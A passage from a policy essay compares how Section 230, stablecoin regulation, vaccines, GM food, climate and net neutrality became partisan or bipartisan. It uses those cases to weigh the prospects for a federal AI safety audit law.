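Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects them when they remove posts in good faith. If someone posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can usually sue that person but not Facebook.

During the 2020 campaign, Trump and Joe Biden both called for Congress to revoke Section 230, but for nearly opposite reasons. Trump thought platforms removed too many conservative posts, while Biden thought they left up too many falsehoods. Revoking it could easily have disappointed both. A platform that feared lawsuits might remove far more posts, which Republicans would dislike, or stop moderating so that it could claim ignorance, which Democrats would dislike.

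Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't revoke Section 230. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. This is a useful precedent for sponsors who hope to attach an AI safety measure to the defence bill, because even Republicans who usually supported Trump wouldn't give up the whole bill for him. But they were voting to save the defence bill, and most of them might have demanded the removal of an unpopular AI clause before it passed.

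Congress has amended Section 230 to address specific harms but has not passed broader reform. In 2018 it removed some protection from websites that facilitate sex trafficking, by votes of 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. In 2024 Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, who had worked together on privacy, proposed letting Section 230 expire at the end of 2025 to force the parties and platforms to negotiate. The House never voted on their bill.

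AI safety could run into the same problem if a bill covered what models say about politics. A Republican might expect auditors to look for bias against conservatives, while a Democrat might expect them to look for racial prejudice or election falsehoods. Both could praise "responsible AI" but disagree once they had to decide what to test. Testing whether models help with biological weapons or hacking avoids that disagreement, because both parties want roughly the same result.

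### Cryptocurrency

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, requires companies that issue stablecoins in the United States to hold at least a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins they issue, and to publish their holdings every month.

The bill nearly became a partisan fight. In May 2025 a Senate motion to take it up failed 48 to 49. Democrats who had been open to the idea wanted stronger safeguards, and some objected to the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. After negotiations, the Senate passed the bill 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, against. The House passed it 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favour.

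The cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily on both parties. Its main super PAC network, Fairshake, spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. About $40 million of that went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had been sceptical of the industry. Fairshake also supported Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, who both won.

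Fear of Fairshake probably made some Democrats more cautious, but that doesn't show that the money bought their votes. Brown might have lost anyway, because Trump won his state by 11 points. Some Democrats also had a legitimate reason to vote yes, since stablecoins already existed and there were few federal rules for them. Voters don't seem to have demanded the law. In a 2024 Pew survey, 63% of Americans had little or no confidence that cryptocurrency was reliable and safe.

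On the day the House passed the GENIUS Act, it also passed a bill to stop the Federal Reserve from issuing its own digital dollar. The vote on that bill was only 219 to 210, with almost all Democrats against. Both bills involved the same industry, president and House members, but the second was about the government's power over money.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's approach for AI. But Fairshake wanted a law that would make its industry more respectable, while a network that opposes AI rules mostly needs Congress to do nothing.

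### Comparing the cases with AI

The table counts the two vaccines separately because their histories were so different.

| Case | Who gave the first cues | Did a president take a side? | Was industry united? | Did voters bear visible costs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Disputed: conservative groups or leading Democrats | Yes | No, though many fossil-fuel companies resisted | Yes, in fuel and power prices | Voters and officials divided by party |
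| Net neutrality | Regulators and campaigners, then Obama | Yes | No, websites opposed broadband companies | Hardly any | Repeated reversals, then defeat in court |
| HPV vaccine | Merck, its lobbying partner and religious conservatives | No | No, manufacturers were competing | Yes, parents had to decide about their own children | Most states rejected a school requirement |
| Hepatitis B vaccine, before 2025 | Health officials and doctors | No | No public industry campaign | Few | States quietly required it |
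| Genetically modified food | Campaigners and Vermont legislators | Barely | Mostly, in wanting to override state laws | Few | Federal disclosure law with support from both parties |
| Section 230 | Politicians in both parties | Yes | Mostly, against repeal | Hardly any | General reform stalled |
| Cryptocurrency | The industry and financial regulators | Yes | Mostly, in wanting a federal law | Few, except for investors | Federal law with support from both parties |
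| AI safety | Researchers, companies and politicians | Yes, but Trump's position has shifted | No | From data centres, but hardly any from audits | No federal law by early December 2026 |

Some of these answers are debatable. "Industry" in the climate case could mean coal companies or solar companies, and an AI researcher who works for a developer belongs in two groups.

The parties often divide over an issue when a president gets involved, but not always. Trump openly supported the GENIUS Act and his family stood to benefit from stablecoins, yet well over a third of Senate Democrats voted for it. The hepatitis B vaccine, by contrast, wasn't a partisan issue for decades, until an administration took a side.

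Visible burdens on voters explain even less about partisan splits. Net neutrality cost most voters nothing they could see on a bill, but it still divided officials by party. Visible burdens probably help opponents once a fight has begun, because opponents can point to a higher price or an unwanted injection. Opponents of frontier audits have no such example. The visible burdens of AI come mainly from data centres, and they have made voters angrier at the industry.

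Industry's position seems more useful if we ask whether companies need Congress to act. Food companies needed a federal law to override Vermont's. Cryptocurrency companies needed one to give stablecoins a clear legal status. Online platforms were also fairly united, but they benefited from existing law, and general reform failed. AI developers are in between, because many want Congress to override state laws, which gives them a reason to accept federal audits, but they can also hope that Trump's agencies will weaken those laws without asking for anything in return.

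If this pattern holds, cooperation is likely to produce a weaker law. The food companies accepted disclosure partly because they could put the information behind a digital code. The Illinois audits that OpenAI and Anthropic backed are similarly limited.

The comparison can't establish any of this firmly. Even if each of the four features had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and the comparison covers only seven histories. These are also well-known disputes whose outcomes are clear, so it's easy to pick out features that seem to explain those outcomes. A fair test would have to include the many technologies that never became controversial.

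The evidence from these cases measures different kinds of conflict. The climate polls compare voters by party, the HPV experiment compares them by cultural values, and the net neutrality votes involve five commissioners. The parties in Congress have also moved further apart since the 1990s, so a hepatitis B vaccine requirement that caused no controversy then might have caused a lot in 2006, whoever introduced it.

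AI differs from all of these earlier cases in some ways that matter for safety law. Companies such as Anthropic warn that their own products could become extremely dangerous and ask for outside checks, which the oil companies of the 1990s did not do. The party more worried about AI has also changed, whereas the parties in McCright and Dunlap's polls only moved further apart.

No sudden disaster decided any of the six cases, either. A serious accident with an AI model could give Congress a reason to act that it never had on climate change or net neutrality. Nuclear power and aviation, where accidents led to new safety rules, might be better guides to what would happen after such an accident.
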